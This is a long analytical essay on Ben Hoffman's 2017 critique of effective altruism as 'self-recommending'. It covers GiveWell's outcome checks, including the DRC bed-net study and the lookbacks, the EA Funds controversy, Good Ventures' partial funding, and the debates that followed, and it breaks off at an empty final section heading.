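# "Effective altruism is self-recommending": Ben Hoffman's critique of trust without verification

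## What the essay said, and about whom

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. It began with charities for the world's poorest people and later expanded to animal welfare and the long-run future, including the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. By 2017 it had a well-known charity evaluator (GiveWell), a grantmaker backed by a multi-billion-dollar donor, and donation funds for its members. In April of that year Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argued that these institutions were treating the trust and money they had attracted as proof that they deserved more of both.

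Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* appeared on his blog, Compass Rose, and on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality, where he wrote as Benquo. The LessWrong copy went up on 21 April 2017 and drew 68 comments. Hoffman then reposted it on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, after some readers encouraged him to. By "self-recommending" he meant that EA had moved from endorsing the best things outside itself to endorsing its own organisations.

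In a comment in the Forum's archive, *All of BenHoffman's Comments + Replies*, Hoffman says he spent a year at GiveWell and its offshoot, the Open Philanthropy Project, where he wrote some of the research reports. By 2017 he had no affiliation with any of the groups he discussed. He also said that everyone he mentioned had always been nice to him.

### The institutions in April 2017

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to recommend evidence-backed charities to donors of all sizes. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, to consider any kind of giving opportunity. Its partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. As Karnofsky recounted in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017), the project served a few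 very large donors and gave up GiveWell's insistence on strong evidence to pursue important and neglected causes, which meant accepting "debatable judgment calls".

When the essay came out, the project was still part of GiveWell. Four days later, the board voted to separate the two, and the split took effect on 1 June. Until then, GiveWell's staff researched giving opportunities, while Good Ventures decided whether to fund them and paid some of GiveWell's running costs, as described in GiveWell's board paper *The Open Philanthropy Project* (2015). Good Ventures later recommended a grant of $2,453,548 to GiveWell to reflect what the project had cost to run in its last eight months there. In December 2025, Tuna was still on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld was on the board of the project, which is now called Coefficient Giving.

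The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009 to recruit people who would pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. It grew into the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an umbrella organisation that MacAskill headed in 2017. That February, CEA announced EA Funds, a service that lets donors choose a cause and have a manager choose the charities. According to CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), every manager worked for GiveWell or the Open Philanthropy Project. Hassenfeld ran the fund for global health, and Lewis Bollard ran the fund for animals. Nick Beckstead ran the funds for the long-run future and for building the movement. He was also a trustee of CEA, which was eligible for money from the movement-building fund.

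Giving What We Can, whose charity recommendations had largely matched GiveWell's for years, presented the funds to its own audience. Someone who took its pledge that spring could therefore follow the movement's advice to EA Funds and hand the money to an employee of the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell housed and Good Ventures funded. CEA disclosed all of this in its launch post. It said it chose these evaluators because it respected them most and because they knew best which gaps Open Philanthropy's own grants would leave.

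### From Ponzi schemes to moral credit

Hoffman opened the essay with a story about a three-year-old whose parents had bought her a behaviour chart. She would earn stickers for eating her vegetables and going to bed on time. One morning they found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting them to be proud.

He then turned to Bernie Madoff, the fund manager who pleaded guilty in 2009 to a fraud involving $50 billion in invented returns. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which an organiser pays old investors with new investors' money and calls it profit. In a pyramid scheme, each generation of members profits from recruiting the next. A speculative bubble has no organiser; buyers' shared expectations push up the price. According to Hoffman, the expected profits in all three come from later entrants rather than from an independently profitable venture. He called the general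 pattern a confidence game, in which someone gains other people's confidence and uses it as leverage to gain more.

His next example was one he did not condemn. The US government collects Social Security taxes, puts them in a trust fund that holds the government's own bonds, and spends the money, partly on today's pensions. The bonds add nothing to its capacity to pay later. Future pensions rest on the expectation that it will go on collecting taxes. Hoffman considered this a kind of Ponzi scheme, though not an obviously unsustainable one, and observed that many people are glad to have it. His worry was about the bookkeeping. It hides how the programme works, and dubious programmes gain the most from that sort of concealment. (The comparison is loose in one respect that matters here. A government can compel the next round of contributions, and a charity evaluator cannot.)

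Hoffman's last step was to replace money with credit for achievement. Someone who applies to run a large institution implicitly claims a track record, perhaps from running a smaller one. Observers usually see only part of that record and infer the rest. In Hoffman's summary, a moral confidence game means treating past promises and past trust as a track record that justifies more trust, so trust grows even though nobody has checked whether the promises were kept.

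Calling something a moral confidence game does not imply fraud or failed programmes. Hoffman accused no one of inventing results or taking money, and he described what he saw more mildly as "a venture with structural reliance on increasing amounts of leverage". A moral confidence game can form around an excellent charity run by people who believe in it, but outsiders lose the means of telling that charity from a poor one. A Ponzi scheme collapses publicly when too many investors ask for their money back, but donors to charity never ask for it back, so no similar event exposes a moral confidence game.

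Invented numbers can illustrate the error in reasoning. Suppose a donor gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that an evaluator is good at its job. The donor reads the evaluator's published analysis and judges that a good evaluator is three times as likely as a bad one to produce work of that quality. The odds triple to 3 to 4, or 43%. The donor then learns that other people have given millions on the evaluator's advice. If they gave only because they had read the same analysis, they would have given whether the evaluator was good or bad, so the probability should stay at 43%. A donor who counts the money as fresh evidence of equal strength triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the evaluator then gets a bigger role because of the money, and the donor counts that the same way, the odds rise to 27 to 4, or 87%, although no one has learned anything about the evaluator's results.

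Critics of the essay objected to two parts of this arithmetic. One is the first tripling, which is legitimate. In the EA Forum thread under *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, the commenter Michael_PJ argued that GiveWell had earned its credibility rather than borrowed it, by showing its reasoning and letting readers judge the quality. Hoffman agreed that this openness was a public service, but replied that making work easy to audit is different from auditing it, and that many people were inferring that the work had been audited because it was easy to audit. Michael_PJ answered that it had never occurred to him to ask whether GiveWell had audited itself, and he still gave it a lot of credit for doing better than most.

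The argument's other weak point is its assumption that the money is not evidence in itself. A commenter on the blog pointed out that Good Ventures could question the staff directly, and compared it to a diner who first tries a restaurant because of its reviews and goes back because of the food. Hoffman replied that a diner knows at once whether the meal was good, whereas someone who follows a mistaken charity recommendation may never find out. The commenter thought most grants could be judged within about two years. If so, continued funding from a donor who had looked would be evidence, but it would be evidence of results only if the donor had looked at results and not just at more reasoning.

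### The seven claims as an argument

Hoffman closed with seven numbered claims and posted each as a separate comment on the blog so that readers could dispute them one at a time. The table lists them in the order the argument uses them.

| Claim | In brief | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good programmes can do without a distorted story; bad ones cannot. | General premise |
| 2 | Moral confidence games are a distortion of this kind, and they help bad programmes more than good ones. | General premise |
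| 5 | To move from evaluating other people's programmes to assuming one's own effectiveness is to play a moral confidence game. | General premise |
| 3 | The Open Philanthropy Project made that move with its $30 million grant to OpenAI, which brought Karnofsky a board seat. | Case |
| 4 | EA made that move with EA Funds. | Case |
| 6 | EA should concentrate on projects of limited scope and argue for each one directly. | Prescription |
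| 7 | EA organisations should entrust more to capable outsiders who do not identify with the movement. | Prescription |

If Hoffman described the two cases accurately, both are moral confidence games under claim 5, and such games favour bad programmes under claim 2. Hoffman concluded that outsiders should wait for results before extending more trust. He did not conclude that the OpenAI grant or EA Funds was bad, nor does that follow from these claims. He said that insiders might well know things about the OpenAI grant that he did not.

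The argument depends heavily on the word "assuming". An organisation that begins to back its own judgement after its record of success has been checked is relying on that record, not playing a confidence game. The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody had compared GiveWell's predictions with what happened, which Hoffman defended at length in the essay but left out of his list. Without that premise, claims 3 and 4 only describe two organisations growing more ambitious.

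The argument for Hoffman's recommendations is looser still, because it holds only if narrow projects and outside managers are easier to check. He had examples of narrow projects. When a reader asked which EA groups already behaved as he wished, he named Charity Science, which had tried writing grant applications, raised less than it hoped, and stopped. He could not think of as many successful examples of trusting outsiders.

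### Do good programmes need a distorted story?

Claim 1 comes from a 2004 blog post by the writer Daniel Davies about lessons from business school. Roblog's *Dan Davies's one-minute MBA* (2023) reports that Davies credited those lessons with his correct and very gloomy forecast of the Iraq War. Hoffman quoted his passage about stock options. Technology companies did not want to record options as an expense, because doing so would discourage firms from granting what was supposed to be a marvellous incentive. Davies's lecturer remarked that if options were so marvellous, companies would want to expense as many as possible so that they could boast about them. Their reluctance was some evidence that the options were a poor deal for shareholders.

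Davies also learned at business school that a known liar's forecasts are worthless and that audit is vital. Hoffman quoted the passage on audit, in which Davies wrote that companies that never check finished projects against their original projections tend to get the forecasts and projects they deserve. This point matters more to Hoffman's argument than the one about stock options because it holds even where nobody has lied. Forecasters who never hear how their forecasts turned out can't improve and have no reason to be careful.

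The stock-option story is weaker support than it looks. Options became a standard part of pay at technology companies, including very successful ones, so resistance to accounting for them plainly was at best weak evidence that they were a bad idea. The blog commenter Aceso Under Glass raised a more fundamental objection, that many donors will listen only to distorted stories because undistorted ones are complicated. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, depends on small donations, and there are probably too few donors who want nuance to keep it at its present size. It could turn to foundations, but then it would have to answer to them. A well-run charity might even keep more of its integrity by slightly simplifying the story it tells the public and avoiding that oversight.

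Hoffman answered the next day that the strategy fails in the long run, because someone shameless can always beat someone who distorts only a little. His example was Donald Trump's defeat of Hillary Clinton. He accepted that charities must simplify, but asked them to pass on the facts that matter most to the donor's decision instead of making the cleverest case for giving. A charity that has told donors its real reasons can later explain which of them changed, while one that told a one-sided story has no honest way to retract it.

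That explains well why candour helps an organisation that changes its mind, but it doesn't answer the objection. The shameless candidate won Hoffman's election, which gives little reason to think the plain truth would have raised the money. Aceso Under Glass preferred a weaker version of the premise, which Hoffman had used before, that distortion works equally well for everyone while the truth works only for good programmes. Under this version a good charity can exaggerate too, but Hoffman still gets what he needed for claim 2, because once everyone exaggerates, donors can no longer tell which charities had a true story to tell.

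### The quarrel over tone

Readers disagreed about Hoffman's discussion of Ponzi schemes, including Madoff's. One commenter on the EA Forum said that long explanations of Ponzi schemes were a bad way to get a criticism heard, and asked why Hoffman, who admitted that such schemes are not always bad, had not gone straight to what he thought was wrong. Another thought that comparing parts of EA to a Ponzi scheme would have been far more inflammatory without the explanation that the resemblance requires no bad intentions, and found the piece "fairly measured".

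When someone on the Forum later summarized the essay as comparing EA to a Ponzi scheme, Hoffman called this an "unfortunate compression". He had found structural similarities to Ponzi schemes in a large share of ventures, including the US government. He conceded that people might have taken the criticism better without that part, but said it would then have been a different and less important criticism.

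He was right that the comparison is useful, because it shows how confidence from new supporters can stand in for results. But he went straight from a toddler and her stickers to a man who knowingly stole billions. A speculative bubble, which needs no organiser or lie, fits his definition better and would have given his readers less to resent.

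## Had GiveWell checked its predictions?

Hoffman's argument depends on the premise that nobody had compared GiveWell's predictions with actual results. Testing that premise requires distinguishing four kinds of information. A prediction of benefit is an estimate, made before the money is given, of how much good a programme will do per dollar. Proof that the work was done shows, for instance, that bed nets reached people's houses. Money moved is GiveWell's count of what donors gave because of its recommendations. An outcome check compares the predicted benefit with the actual benefit after the programme has run.

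GiveWell drew its predictions from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, and it audited charities to check that they were running their programmes and to find out the cost. Hoffman called this an excellent way to generate a prediction. He also thought GiveWell was more careful than the Gates Foundation, which had described its impact to Warren Buffett by reporting improvements across the whole developing world. But GiveWell measured its own impact by website visits and the money it moved to charities, and as far as Hoffman could tell, it had never checked whether the promised benefits had appeared.

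### The evidence in 2017

VillageReach, which worked on vaccine logistics in Mozambique, was GiveWell's top-rated charity for 2009, 2010 and much of 2011. GiveWell estimated that it could save a life for about $1,000 and directed more than $2 million to it, enough by that estimate to save about 2,000 lives. In late 2011 GiveWell took it off the list, saying publicly that the project had limited room for more funding. But when Hoffman asked by email about a retrospective, GiveWell replied that it had found problems in the project's expansion and reasons to doubt its original conclusion about the pilot, so it had not made a retrospective a priority.

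Hoffman thought few readers of the public page would guess any of this. GiveWell's impact page still counted the $2 million, and he argued that GiveWell should subtract money it had sent to a programme it no longer believed in. Subtracting it goes too far, since the donors might otherwise have given to something worse. But a total that stays the same when GiveWell loses faith in a recommendation measures how persuasive GiveWell was. GiveWell did reanalyse the data behind its recommendation and change its mind, but it never found out how many people VillageReach had saved.

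His other example was the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets and had been a GiveWell top charity for years. GiveWell had evidence that people received and used the nets, but none about what then happened to malaria in those areas. AMF had once expected to collect malaria case rates and shared some in 2016, but considered the data too poor to show real trends. GiveWell did not analyse the data closely and said on a supplementary page that it would stop following AMF's progress in collecting them. As Hoffman summarised it, GiveWell stopped checking whether the nets reduced malaria because the data were noisy.

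In 2012, MacAskill had raised a related worry that a charity evaluator could be wrong for years without anyone noticing, whereas a business that makes mistakes loses money. He suggested that GiveWell pay two leading development economists to review its recommendations independently. GiveWell discontinued external reviews in August 2013, citing their cost, its limited capacity and the scrutiny it was already getting, but said it intended to bring them back eventually. Hoffman, writing nearly four years later, left readers to judge how much weight to give that assurance. Such reviews could have found mistakes in GiveWell's models, but they would not have measured outcomes such as how many children caught malaria.

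### The quarrel over bed nets

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about statistics, called the AMF example "an unfair gotcha" in a comment on Hoffman's Forum post. Researchers run randomised trials because case counts from the field cannot show what caused a change. Malaria might rise in a district for reasons unrelated to its new nets, just as patients on a new drug may die more often than patients who aren't taking it. If AMF's districts had shown no improvement, nobody should have concluded that nets don't work, because the trials were much better evidence. Gwern argued that data aren't worth collecting if they can't change a decision. He agreed that a funder should check whether the right people got the nets and used them, but as far as he knew GiveWell and AMF did that.

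Hoffman found it hard to believe that an effect big enough to show up in trials would usually be undetectable when AMF handed out nets on a massive scale. If noise would hide it, he argued, someone should be able to show that with numbers, and GiveWell should have put the point in its main summary. Gwern answered that correlations can easily be several times the true effect, in either direction, and pointed to his own collection of studies comparing the two. In Gwern's view, follow-up data could reveal side effects or poor delivery, but should not be used to reopen the original question, which would be "double jeopardy". Hoffman replied that donors should want double jeopardy, because people were spending a great deal on nets and because ignoring later results leads to publication bias. He also thought that most of Gwern's examples were retrospective studies of individuals, and so a poor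 guide to a planned campaign covering a whole population. He conceded that noise might hide the effect, but had seen no sign that anyone at GiveWell had done the calculation.

As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose nets cut malaria cases by 20%, while year-to-year changes from other causes have a standard deviation of 40% in a typical district. In a single district, the effect is half the size of an ordinary swing, too small to detect by comparing cases before and after. Averaging the change over 64 districts whose swings are independent divides the standard error by eight, the square root of 64, bringing it down to 5%. A 20% drop is then four standard errors from zero and easy to detect.

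That favours Hoffman, but it assumes that districts vary independently. Mosquitoes breed in standing water, so a wet year can raise malaria everywhere at once. Shocks common to all districts do not average out. If they have a standard deviation of 15%, no number of districts will bring the standard error below 15%, and the 20% drop is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. Averaging also doesn't help if clinics test more people after a campaign and so record more cases. To separate the effect of the nets from the common shocks, a researcher needs to compare these districts with places that had the same weather but no new nets.

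The assumed 20% is not a generous estimate of the effect of nets. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (August 2026), GiveWell uses a 2018 systematic review of trials by Pryce and colleagues to estimate that each year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying of malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. But protection fades quickly. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), more than 80% of children under age one sleep under a net just after a campaign, about half do two years later, and about a fifth do after three. The average effect over the whole cycle between campaigns would therefore be smaller than the trials suggest.

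### What GiveWell found in the DRC

GiveWell finally ran a good version of the check in 2026. Net campaigns reach the DRC's 26 provinces at different times, and a household survey in 2023–24 had asked women about their children's births and deaths. GiveWell's researchers could therefore compare children born just before a campaign with those born just after it. They used provinces on other schedules to account for nationwide changes, which works as long as campaigns did not coincide with other local improvements.

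In a GiveWell podcast recorded in April, the researcher Steven Brownstone put the reduction in children's risk of death from any cause at 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 32%. GiveWell published a lower figure in August, from a different method and only for rural areas with a lot of malaria. *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone is compatible with no effect. A joint test of all the groups of children born after a campaign gave stronger evidence (p = 0.021).

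GiveWell's model had predicted that nets would cut malaria deaths by 28% in the first year. Malaria may account for up to half of child deaths in these areas, so the model implied that deaths from all causes would fall by at most about 14%, close to the 16% observed. April's figure of 27% was nearly double that upper limit, although Hassenfeld had presented it as a sign that GiveWell's expectations had held up well. An independent researcher has since tried to replicate the analysis, and in August GiveWell was still reviewing the results.

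This partly supports both sides of the 2017 argument. Brownstone thought cruder comparisons of regions had failed because so many other things affect child mortality, which is close to what Gwern had said. But Alex Cohen, who leads the team responsible, said in GiveWell's June 2026 webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* that this kind of survey data and the staggered campaigns had been available before, and that GiveWell had lacked the staff to use them. Cohen said the AI tool Claude Code now made the work quicker.

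Gwern was wrong that follow-up could not affect decisions. The trials had settled whether nets work, but a funder also needs to know how well they work in a particular country and for how long. Partly because of this research, GiveWell made its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets across the DRC. Because nets there wear out quickly, the grant also pays for campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five of the provinces where malaria kills the most children.

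### Judging the reasoning instead

Many of GiveWell's supporters thought they could trust it without outcome data because they had read its reasoning. Michael_PJ had a good argument for this. With a record of results, donors could estimate how much good to expect from GiveWell's advice. Evidence of sound judgement shows only that they will do better with the advice than without it, but that may be enough for deciding where to give. He admitted that a community that judges recommendations by whether they seem sensible is prone to groupthink, so he wanted more retrospectives.

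Hoffman's answer, that work can be easy to audit without anyone having audited it, is partly a claim about whether readers had checked GiveWell's work. When a commenter on his blog objected that many people had judged GiveWell's arguments for themselves, he replied in 2019 that people were too often surprised to hear what GiveWell had never checked. GiveWell also published less than its reputation for openness suggests. On a page about its own shortcomings, it says that in 2016 it did not yet publish the full rationale for each of its funding decisions.

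Someone who had recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, between 2017 and 2020 later commented on the blog that they had almost no ability to judge MIRI's research, much of which was secret. They had deferred to its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, after being impressed by his philosophical writing, and imagined that many early supporters of GiveWell had done much the same after reading its blog posts. The commenter thought good analysis was real evidence of competence because it is hard to fake, but that these supporters had skipped the much harder work of checking GiveWell's track record. Another comment in the thread described people who assumed that plenty of others in such a clever and careful community must have double-checked GiveWell's work.

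So the objection succeeds against the strong reading of Hoffman's essay, that GiveWell had earned no trust. A reader who worked through GiveWell's analysis had a reason to trust it that was independent of other people's gifts, which the donor in the earlier example counted as evidence. How much to trust it depends on how often careful reasoning gives the wrong answer, which can only be learned by checking results.

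### The first lookbacks

GiveWell began publishing formal reviews of past grants, which it calls lookbacks, in July 2025. In a comment on GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), a reader asked how lookbacks differed from the reviews GiveWell had been doing since 2011. A staff member replied that GiveWell had reviewed charities' performance and assessed major failures, but had "never conducted a formal evaluation of our past grants until now". This reply, made eight years after Hoffman's critique, largely confirms his factual premise.

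| Programme | Expected | Later estimate or finding | What GiveWell compared with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: cash for vaccinations, Nigeria ($17 million) | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | Costs and enrolment |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A, Nigeria ($5.5 million spent) | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | Vitamin deficiency and coverage |
| Results for Development: pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | More amoxicillin in clinics | Availability up from about 50% to 90% | Supplies of amoxicillin and other medicines |
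| AMF: nets, DRC | Child deaths down by up to 14% in the first year | 16% | Child deaths |

Only the AMF review checks the most important benefit against outcomes. The figures for deaths averted by the two Nigerian programmes are new predictions based on better information. New Incentives did well because enrolling each child cost about $20 instead of $40, thanks to economies of scale, efficiency savings and a fall in the Nigerian currency. GiveWell still relies on an older trial for the effect of the payments and did not measure whether fewer children died. Such estimates are also fragile. Twelve days after publishing, GiveWell found a mistake in its New Incentives analysis, and correcting it raised the estimate of deaths averted by all $120 million it had directed to the charity from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

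Even so, the reviews bear on Michael_PJ's argument, because they revealed mistakes large enough to affect which charity a donor should choose as well as how much good the donor can expect. GiveWell had rated the vitamin A programme at about 24 times its benchmark of plain cash transfers. It now puts the figure between 2 and 11, depending on the state. New data showed that fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and that more would have received supplements anyway. Helen Keller Intl left two states soon after starting work there because GiveWell's revised estimates fell below its funding threshold.

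In Tanzania, the charity advised the government on its supply of amoxicillin, an antibiotic. GiveWell found that amoxicillin's availability had improved faster than that of medicines the project had not targeted. This comparison measured the outcome for supply, but not for deaths from pneumonia. GiveWell also reviewed five advisory grants like this one, worth about $45 million in all, and thought they had broadly met their goals. GiveWell was highly uncertain, because the governments might have made the same progress without help.

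### Forecasts, critics and a reversal

GiveWell also scores its forecasts. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that by late 2024 it knew the answers to 198 of the 660 predictions it had made about grants between 2021 and 2023. Events that staff had given a 10% to 20% chance, averaging 17%, happened 25% of the time. Staff slightly overestimated the chances of events they thought were likely. These scores are respectable, but the forecasts are only partly a check on outcomes, because some were about GiveWell's own future decisions or estimates rather than what a programme achieved. GiveWell could not settle others on time because it had not finished the analysis.

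The same announcement offered outsiders $2,250 in prizes, paid by the forecasting site Metaculus and other contributors, for insightful comments on a selection of GiveWell's forecasts. In *Winners of the Forecast with GiveWell series*, the judges praised a sharp critique of a Sierra Leone study on treating diarrhoea, although most of its points had little to do with the forecast itself. GiveWell has also commissioned a report by Justin Sandefur on whether other funders would pay for its top charities' programmes if it did not. That is closer to what MacAskill had wanted, but like the prizes, it tests GiveWell's reasoning.

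An independent evaluation led to GiveWell's clearest reversal. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended about $65 million for Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme of the charity Evidence Action that puts chlorine tanks beside rural water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. By the end of 2023 the programme seemed to be on course. It had about 53,000 dispensers against 51,000 planned, and Evidence Action's staff had recorded a chlorination rate of 56% against a forecast of 55%. But in March 2024, researchers on a separate study in Kenya shared much lower rates from some of the same villages.

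GiveWell's first reassessment corrected its estimates too little. In its September 2025 *Lookback* on the grant, GiveWell assumed that Uganda and Malawi had 25% fewer users than it had thought, and cut its estimate of deaths averted in 2022 and 2023 from 2,300 to 1,900. It had already paid for independent surveys in both countries. These found roughly 2 million users instead of 5 million, as Hassenfeld and a colleague explained in GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, recorded in February 2026. Evidence Action's own staff had measured chlorine by matching water samples to a colour wheel, which requires some judgement, and GiveWell thinks several small errors of this sort compounded one another.

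GiveWell declined to renew its funding for Evidence Action's dispenser programme in Uganda and Malawi. Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and keeping 55% of it in Uganda. A year earlier, it had decided to phase out about 56% of its dispensers in Kenya. In the part of Uganda it will still serve, it expects about 470,000 of 1.8 million people to use the dispensers, preventing about 280 child deaths a year, according to its *Following the Evidence Even When It’s Hard*.

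The surveys counted users, not deaths, so they checked only one step in the prediction. Hoffman had been willing to take that step on trust because he accepted that GiveWell could verify that charities did their work. A careful reader of GiveWell's analysis could not have found the error, because it was in the underlying data. GiveWell still thinks the original grant was right given what it knew in 2022, but says it should have paid for independent verification sooner. All its recent grants for safe water include outside surveys.

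## EA Funds and the concentration of trust

When GiveWell recommended water dispensers, donors knew what they were paying for, and surveyors could later count the people who used the dispensers. Donors to EA Funds in 2017 were instead paying for a manager's future decisions. Hoffman saw the funds as the third stage in how the movement asked for money, the stage he called self-recommending.

Effective altruists first argued that money goes much further in poor countries, and pointed to certain charities as proof. Giving What We Can started with this pitch, and within a year 64 people had joined, with pledges worth $21 million. Hoffman admired this stage because the founders urged people to do what they were already doing, using the arguments that had persuaded the founders themselves, and anyone who disagreed could easily walk away.

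By the second stage, the leaders believed that other causes, such as preventing human extinction, did even more good. They argued that because they had found excellent poverty charities, donors should also trust their advice about more unusual projects, some of which their friends ran. In the third stage, the leaders asked donors to trust whoever they themselves trusted, and to give the money to the staff of a multi-billion-dollar foundation. Hoffman described this as moving money from ordinary people to the extremely wealthy. That description was unfair, since Moskovitz and Tuna kept none of the money. But CEA had said that, at worst, a donation would add to Open Philanthropy's funding in that area, and that this would still be a great outcome.

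Hoffman thought the change of cause had surprised people. He recalled that many people at the movement's 2015 conference near San Francisco had expected a focus on global poverty but found one on AI. An organiser replied that the programme had one panel on AI and three talks on poverty, that people remembered the AI panel because Elon Musk was on it, and that the organisers had tried to get Bill Gates too.

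### "The highest impact option"

CEA presented the funds as an experiment. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, suggested they might be among the best options for many individual donors and promised to reassess after three months. Hoffman and others objected that Open Philanthropy was already struggling to give away the money it had. CEA's senior marketing manager answered that using Open Philanthropy's staff as managers was the best way to get a first version running, and that they would probably not be the only managers in the long run. Hoffman accepted this. He had heard that donors were asking for such a service, and saw nothing wrong with taking money from people who wanted to give it.

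The advertising changed Hoffman's mind. The "Donate Effectively" link on the movement's main website led straight to the funds, and in early April Giving What We Can was recommending them "as the highest impact option for donors", which it later changed to "for most donors". GiveWell, by contrast, claimed only that its top charities were evidence-backed, thoroughly vetted and underfunded. Hoffman argued that nobody could know the funds were the best choice for donors in general. He also argued that the hard sell spoiled the experiment, because it could now show only whether donors believed CEA's assurances, not whether they wanted the funds. CEA still decided to keep the funds going, and announced the decision in EA Funds' *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017).

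Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that was part of CEA, pointed out an error in Hoffman's passage on marketing. Hoffman thanked him and cut what he called unreliable information, but kept the quotation from Giving What We Can. Unlike the version on Hoffman's blog, the Forum copy still has a stray reference to a marketing email.

### Trusting a fund instead of a list

Michael_PJ, who had defended GiveWell's reasoning, did not see what had changed. He argued that the movement used to tell donors to give to certain charities and now told them to give to a fund that would pass the money to certain charities, and that in both cases it claimed to know better than the donor. He thought donors who get all their information from one source have only an illusion of control when they choose for themselves. Hoffman answered that people can disagree with an argument for a particular charity,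 whereas a request for trust makes the question about who is asking. In the end, both thought the funds were fine for people who wanted them but that CEA was overselling them.

Michael_PJ said he would worry if CEA advertised a fund as the most effective way to donate and then sent all the money to EA organisations. That did not happen, but a commenter later counted $1,655,264 out of $7,372,728, or 22%, going to CEA's affiliates. The figure shows that CEA had a stake in the advice it gave, though it isn't damning, because one of the four funds existed to support such groups.

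Vaughan replied that CEA had argued openly for Beckstead, who managed two of the funds, by listing his past grants and writings. Hoffman agreed that the launch post and fund pages were clear, but he was thinking of someone who arrived through the movement's public introduction. That introduction emphasized measurement and the PlayPump, a merry-go-round meant to pump water for African villages that became a well-known example of untested charity. After being taught to check everything, that person would find two funds that amounted to letting Beckstead do what he thought sensible. Hoffman thought this was a good idea, but very far from the approach illustrated by the PlayPump story.

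The strongest reply concerned Giving What We Can. Hoffman had argued that people who no longer believed in giving a tenth of their income to poverty charities could not honestly urge others to do it. He thought they should write to the members, explain why they had changed their minds, and offer the brand to someone who still believed in it. Alexander Gordon-Brown, a donor who worked in finance, pointed out that the pledge had not mentioned global poverty since December 2014. It asked people to give to effective charities, which the leaders were doing. He gave mostly to poverty charities and his housemate cared most about AI, but they supported each other's giving and referred like-minded people to each other. The old wording had also put off many people who feared they might change their minds about causes.

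This defeats the charge that the leaders did not practise what they preached. Hoffman fell back on the claims that Giving What We Can kept implicitly promising one thing and delivering another, and that AI risk was a poor fit for charity aimed at the general public. Gordon-Brown asked for evidence for the first claim and got no answer in that thread, though Hoffman told others on the Forum that the group's page on what donors could achieve was still mainly about poverty.

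### Why not fund the top charities in full?

Two months earlier, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman had asked whether Good Ventures, the movement's biggest donor, believed GiveWell's figures. Good Ventures planned to give away around $10 billion, yet in 2015 GiveWell advised it to fill only part of the funding gaps of GiveWell's top charities.

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set out the reasoning. If Good Ventures filled whatever gap remained each year, other people's gifts would only reduce the amount it paid, so they would have good reason to stop giving. GiveWell therefore recommended "splitting", in which Good Ventures paid a fixed share regardless of what others gave. Good Ventures would give the larger of two amounts: the $24.9 million needed to cover the most urgent needs, or half of the roughly $89 million in funding gaps that were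 clearly better to fill than giving to cash transfers and that suited individual donors. The larger amount was the half share, about $44.4 million.

Hoffman thought this misled donors. They would infer that Good Ventures considered these charities among the best uses of its money and that it couldn't afford to fund them fully, and both were unlikely to be true. He also argued that anti-poverty programs could not absorb unlimited money at GiveWell's cost per life saved. Either that figure was wrong, or returns would fall sharply as the charities grew, or a few billion dollars could eliminate whole categories of disease.

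Some people have since restated this on the EA Forum as the claim that Open Philanthropy alone could almost have wiped out malaria if GiveWell's numbers were right. One reader objected that no amount of money could do that at present, since even a perfect vaccine rollout would cut malaria by less than half. The claim also fails on arithmetic, because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. At $5,000 a life, preventing every death would cost $3 billion annually, so $10 billion would last just over three years. The cost per life would also rise, because a charity that starts where nets do the most good has to move on to places where they do less. Hoffman's second possibility is therefore close to certain, and it is compatible with GiveWell's figures being right for the next few million dollars. But it doesn't explain why Good Ventures left half of an $89 million funding gap open.

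In a long comment on the Forum copy of *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Karnofsky explained the decision not to fully fund GiveWell's top charities. In 2015 his team had guessed that the last dollar Good Ventures ever gave would do slightly less good than a dollar given to those charities. He said that fully funding them would have slightly improved Good Ventures' own giving but made other people's worse, and would have been hard to reverse. He denied that anyone was misled. He thought most GiveWell donors did not base their giving on Open Philanthropy's opinions, and many had never heard of it. In his view, they believed, roughly correctly, that their money would buy nets that would otherwise go undelivered.

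GiveWell and Good Ventures had already dropped splitting in 2016. Good Ventures now set a budget for the top charities based on its other priorities, and that year it was $50 million. Karnofsky's team also now thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that Good Ventures' last dollar would probably do more good than a dollar given to the top charities. This explains the partial funding, but it strengthens another of Hoffman's complaints. If GiveWell's closest partner expected to find better uses for its money, GiveWell should have said more plainly that its charities were "top" only among those with strong evidence. Hoffman also wanted donors who felt misled to be able to get their money back.

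The partner, Coefficient Giving, has since raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It attributed this one-off increase mainly to the growth it expects in future giving by Good Ventures and others.

### The funds after 2017

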